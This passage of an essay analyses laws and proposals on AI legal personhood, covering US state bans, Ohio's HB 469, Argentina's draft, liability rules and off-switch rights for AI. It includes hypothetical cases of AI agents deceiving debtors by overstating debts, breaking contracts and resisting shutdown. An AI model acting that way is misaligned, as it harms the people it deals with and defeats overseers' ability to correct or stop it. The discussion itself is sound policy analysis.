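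The bills' sponsors had different worries. The Utah sponsor wanted to stop people from "weaponizing" personhood. The Washington sponsor introduced his bill after Everett voters gave legal rights to a river, a vote he blamed on an anti-development agenda. The Oklahoma sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their AI, as Air Canada seemed to do with its chatbot.

Many of these bills have not become law. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma was not among the four states with a ban by September. Wisconsin's AB 959, which failed, would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal right and declared that they are not conscious. Missouri and Ohio have considered similar declarations.

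The four statutes change little for now, because American law already treats AI systems as things. Their main effect is to stop judges from deciding otherwise. When New York's highest court refused to free the elephant Happy, it suggested that legislatures should settle such questions, and these legislatures have done so. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which represented Happy, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

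### What Ohio would forbid

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced, is much more detailed. Under the bill, an AI system could not marry a human or another AI system. It also could not own land, money or intellectual property, or serve as a director or manager of a company. The system could not be held liable for anything, so whoever owned or used it would be responsible for the harm it did. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce that responsibility.

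In some respects the bill is closer to Argentina's than the slogans suggest:

| Question | Argentina's draft | Ohio's HB 469 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI system be a legal person? | No, but a company that it operates can | No |
| Can it sit on a company's board? | Disputed, and the government now wants responsible humans | No |
| Who pays for harm it does? | The company, from its own assets | The owner or user, or the developer if a defect caused the harm |
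| When can a victim reach the people behind a company? | When the company serves to break the law or frustrate others' rights | When they deliberately underfunded it, used it to hide liability, or controlled the AI while sheltering behind it |

Neither bill treats software as a person, but they differ in how far people may leave it to act on its own. Ohio's ban on AI directors is unusual. AI Frontiers points out that the enacted statutes leave open whether something other than a person can run a company, so somebody in Idaho could perhaps set up a company much like Milei's.

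HB 469 also declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes". The rules about liability don't depend on this declaration, because a company can pay damages without feeling anything and an owner can be liable for a machine whether or not it suffers. The declaration matters only to someone who thinks we might owe an AI system something for its own sake.

Claggett's reason is religious. He believes that only humans are made in the image of God, and he told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". He is right that fluent speech is poor evidence of humanity. But real donkeys are sentient without being human, so the fact that a machine isn't human doesn't show that it has no feelings.

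In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within ten years was 25 to 30%. These estimates are guesses, and Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He proposes that the bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. He exaggerates when he says that the laws close the question permanently, since legislatures can repeal them, but an expiry date would at least make legislators look at the evidence again.

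### Giving an agent something to lose

The four statutes would also rule out a proposal by the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful. An AI agent with long-term goals needs money or computing power to pursue them. If the law let it own these things, a court could take them away. A system that planned ahead would then have a reason to obey the law, even if it felt no fear or shame.

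Suppose an agent trades on its own account with $500,000. It could gain $30,000 by breaking a contract, with a 20% chance that a court would find out and fine it $300,000. The fine costs it $60,000 on average, so it does better by keeping the contract. An agent with no assets would break the contract, because the court could not collect the fine.

This could give software something to lose if it is sanctioned, which is the condition it most plainly fails to meet. AI Frontiers adds that a judge could bar a lawbreaking agent from using computing power, which would work rather like imprisonment. Fines can already influence companies, which have no feelings, although they work through the fear of the people in charge.

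The argument holds only if the agent's choices depend on what it stands to lose, and the evidence so far doesn't show that they do in current systems. In tests by Libert and colleagues, the systems' decisions depended heavily on phrasing, and a fine will not reliably deter a system like that. AI Frontiers concedes that researchers still have to find out when legal incentives would influence an AI system.

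Even if the incentives worked, they would only make the agent easier to manage, which for Strawson was not enough for accountability.

### Ten million dollars of harm, ten thousand in the bank

The agent also cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, focuses on this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when someone would still have enough reason to be careful.

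If an AI entity holds $10,000 and causes a loss of $10 million, its victims can recover only $10,000 and must bear the other $9.99 million themselves.

The effect on safety may be worse. Imagine that the entity has a 1% chance of causing this loss in any year, and that a safety check costing $20,000 a year would reduce the chance to 0.1%. The check would save an average of $90,000 a year in harm, so it is well worth buying. But the entity, or whoever owns it, compares the price only with what it could lose itself:

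| Assets at risk | Average yearly loss without the check | Average yearly loss with it | Is the check worth $20,000 to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | $10 | No |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | No |
| $2.5 million | $25,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

The check is worth buying only when the entity has about $2.2 million to lose. A law could require it to hold that much, but Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide the business among many of them. An owner with $10 million could split it among five companies holding $2 million each. If one causes harm, the other four lose nothing, so the check is no longer worth buying. Human owners can do this too, but their companies usually need staff and offices. The Argentine draft would make it even easier, because it allows one single-owner company to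 own another.

Zucca's second problem is that many entities may run on the same model. If a thousand entities each had a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of harm in a year, and their failures were unrelated, about ten would fail each year. An insurer could cover the $1 million of harm by charging each entity about $1,000. But if the risk came from a flaw in a shared model, most years would pass without a failure, and then all thousand might fail together. The insurer would owe $100 million, having collected $1 million that year.

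Ordinary solvency rules may not help. One standard in insurance regulation requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happened once in 300 years could fall outside that rule, so nobody would have to set money aside for it or would save money by preventing it.

The model's developer is best placed to remove a shared flaw, but Zucca estimates that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules. He compares the developer to a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors, where regulators make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk. If an AI developer kept 5% of the $9.99 million in our example, it would pay about $500,000. Zucca thinks the developer should bear nearly all of what the entities using its model cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe how careful it was. He also wants courts to combine the assets of entities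 under common control.

This is a strong answer to Salib and Goldstein wherever an AI entity has an owner, because the owner decides how much money the entity holds and what it spends on safety. An agent that nobody owned would be a different case, since it would be risking its own property. But a fine could deter it only up to the value of that property. If it had no money, it could perhaps be punished by losing its access to computing power, as a penniless human can be sent to prison.

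If the law adopted Zucca's rules, personhood for the entity would seem to add little for its victims, because they could recover their money from the developer or the owner, who are already legal persons. Suing the entity itself, as with a ship, might still be convenient if its owner were out of reach.

### Which copy should pay?

Taking an agent's money or computing power deters it only if the agent can't carry on elsewhere. Suppose a debt-collection firm runs 200 copies of an agent. One copy discovers that people pay more when its letters overstate their debts, and it stores this trick in its memory. The firm sees the profits and replaces 50 other copies with duplicates of that one. By the time a victim complains, the original copy has finished its work and no longer exists.

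A court could punish the fifty duplicates. Unlike Locke's twins, each has the original's memory of the deed, so a simple version of Locke's test would count all fifty as the culprit. Punishing the underlying model would be even cruder, because a hospital might be using the same model for something harmless. A developer can also change a model's character in an afternoon by retraining it. If that happened before the hearing, the court would have to decide whether the new version was still the offender.

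Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, note that in current systems a single model runs as billions of brief, overlapping instances on different servers, each of which may adopt different personas. A persona can behave consistently across instances, but Alexander and Simon do not think this amounts to the lasting identity that accountability requires. They think some robots might be easier cases, such as one whose hardware stores its long-term memory, does all of its thinking and no one else's, and cannot be backed up.

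The law has a simpler solution for companies, which is to register them. Just as the ferry company remained the same defendant under a new name, a registered AI entity could keep its number and bank account whatever software it used, so a court would know which account to fine. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, suggested to CNA that Argentina give AI agents a digital identity for their dealings with people and firms.

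A register is enough to assign liability, because a legislature can decide by rule whose money is at stake. But it doesn't show that the entity losing the money is the one that did wrong. It also deters an agent only if the agent cares about the account at stake. An agent could let that account be emptied if an unregistered copy would serve its aims just as well.

### One mind that lasts

The case for legal status so far has been based on its practical usefulness, regardless of whether machines feel anything. The other argument is that some machine might deserve the status for its own sake. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argued in November 2026 that this kind of personhood requires a unified and lasting consciousness, and they doubted that AI has one.

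The doubt is reasonable for language models. Even if producing each answer involved some experience, it isn't obvious that thousands of simultaneous conversations would belong to one subject, or that anything would continue after a conversation ended. A person who makes a promise on Monday is still there on Friday to keep it or feel bad about breaking it.

But unity and duration seem more important for accountability than for being wronged. A mind that existed for only ten minutes could not answer next month for what it had done, but anyone who caused it pain for fun during those ten minutes would have wronged it. People with severe amnesia remember little of their recent past, and we still think it is wrong to hurt them. Hoel and Aguirre's requirement is therefore a plausible condition for full moral personhood, but a being might fail it and still be a moral patient.

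Alexander and Simon describe an unresolved dispute about whether machines could be conscious. One side thinks the mind is a kind of computation that could run on many materials, and the other thinks feelings are necessarily biological. Simon and other researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have worked on a list of features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, and they found no obvious technical barrier to building a system with those features. That isn't evidence that such a system would feel anything, because the theories may be wrong.

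Uncertainty about whether AI systems have moral status can be useful to companies. Anthropic calls its model's status "deeply uncertain", and Rost reports that critics see such talk as a way of deflecting oversight. Legislators have good reason to worry that a developer could cite its product's possible feelings to avoid turning it off. But they could forbid that excuse without deciding what the product feels, as California has forbidden the excuse that a machine acted autonomously.

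### An off-switch for a person

Bengio, Harari, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the physicist Max Tegmark fear that giving rights to AI systems would make it harder to turn off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would still allow people to turn it off. They do not think current language models qualify as persons and do not recommend building systems that would, but they ask what the law should do if somebody builds one anyway.

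Alexander and Simon first set aside companies. A government can dissolve a company it has created, so a machine with only that kind of legal personality already has an off-switch. The problem arises only if the law recognised a machine as a *natural* person, a status now limited to human beings. Such a machine, they suppose, would have a right to go on existing, much as humans have a right to life.

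They then distinguish a *kill-switch*, which permanently deletes a system, from an *off-switch*, which suspends it. An off-switch keeps the system's *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) and a record of its current state, so that it can later resume where it stopped. They argue that suspension restricts only the system's liberty and does not end its existence. The law already restricts people's liberty for the safety of others, through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory hospital treatment, as long as it gives them a fair procedure. A human detainee also lives through the detention and loses that part of his life, whereas a suspended machine would presumably experience nothing.

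The distinction is a good one, but an indefinite suspension would be very hard to tell from deletion. Alexander and Simon subject the off-switch to regular safety reviews, but a review would protect the machine only if the machine had a real chance of passing. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem when it required states to give some young offenders a realistic chance of release.

Their argument also depends partly on their suggested criteria for personhood. Besides reasoning, autonomy, lasting identity and perhaps consciousness, they suggest requiring a strong tendency to act morally and an ability to keep promises. By these criteria, a system that nobody could align would probably not be a person, so it would have no rights that prevented us from switching it off. That makes rights and safety easier to reconcile, but we don't apply such criteria to people. Glass did not lose his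 right to life by lying, and infants have rights long before they can promise anything. Alexander and Simon can reply that sentient beings may deserve protection without being persons, as animals do under welfare laws. A dangerous but sentient machine would then be a moral patient, and we would still need some reason to suspend it, not just to delete it.

None of this would help much against a machine that resisted being turned off. Alexander and Simon suggest that a system with rights would have more reason to cooperate because it could expect a hearing and an eventual restart. That might be true of a machine that trusted the courts, but nobody has been able to test this yet.

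### One right at a time

Most of these disputes are about different rights and duties within legal personhood. If Leibo and colleagues are right that a community can assign these separately as it needs them, a legislature could let victims sue an AI agent and require the agent to hold a fund, without letting it vote or marry.

The risks also differ between parts of legal personhood. AI Frontiers warns that an agent with full property rights might accumulate great wealth and power, and that a company could make millions of copies of an AI with the right to vote. It recommends narrow bans, such as on AI voting or marrying humans. The existing statutes are much broader, and would probably also bar an agent with a fund to compensate its victims, because it would count as a legal person.

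The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of giving AI some form of legal personality in a 2025 discussion paper. It made no recommendation. It thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that the discussion should start now.

A piecemeal approach has a political weakness, because the owners of AI systems will want some parts of the bundle much more than others. Argentina's bill kept limited liability for the owners but, according to Firtman, left out Kargieman's safeguards. Bullrich's amendment would restore at least the requirement that a human answer for the company.
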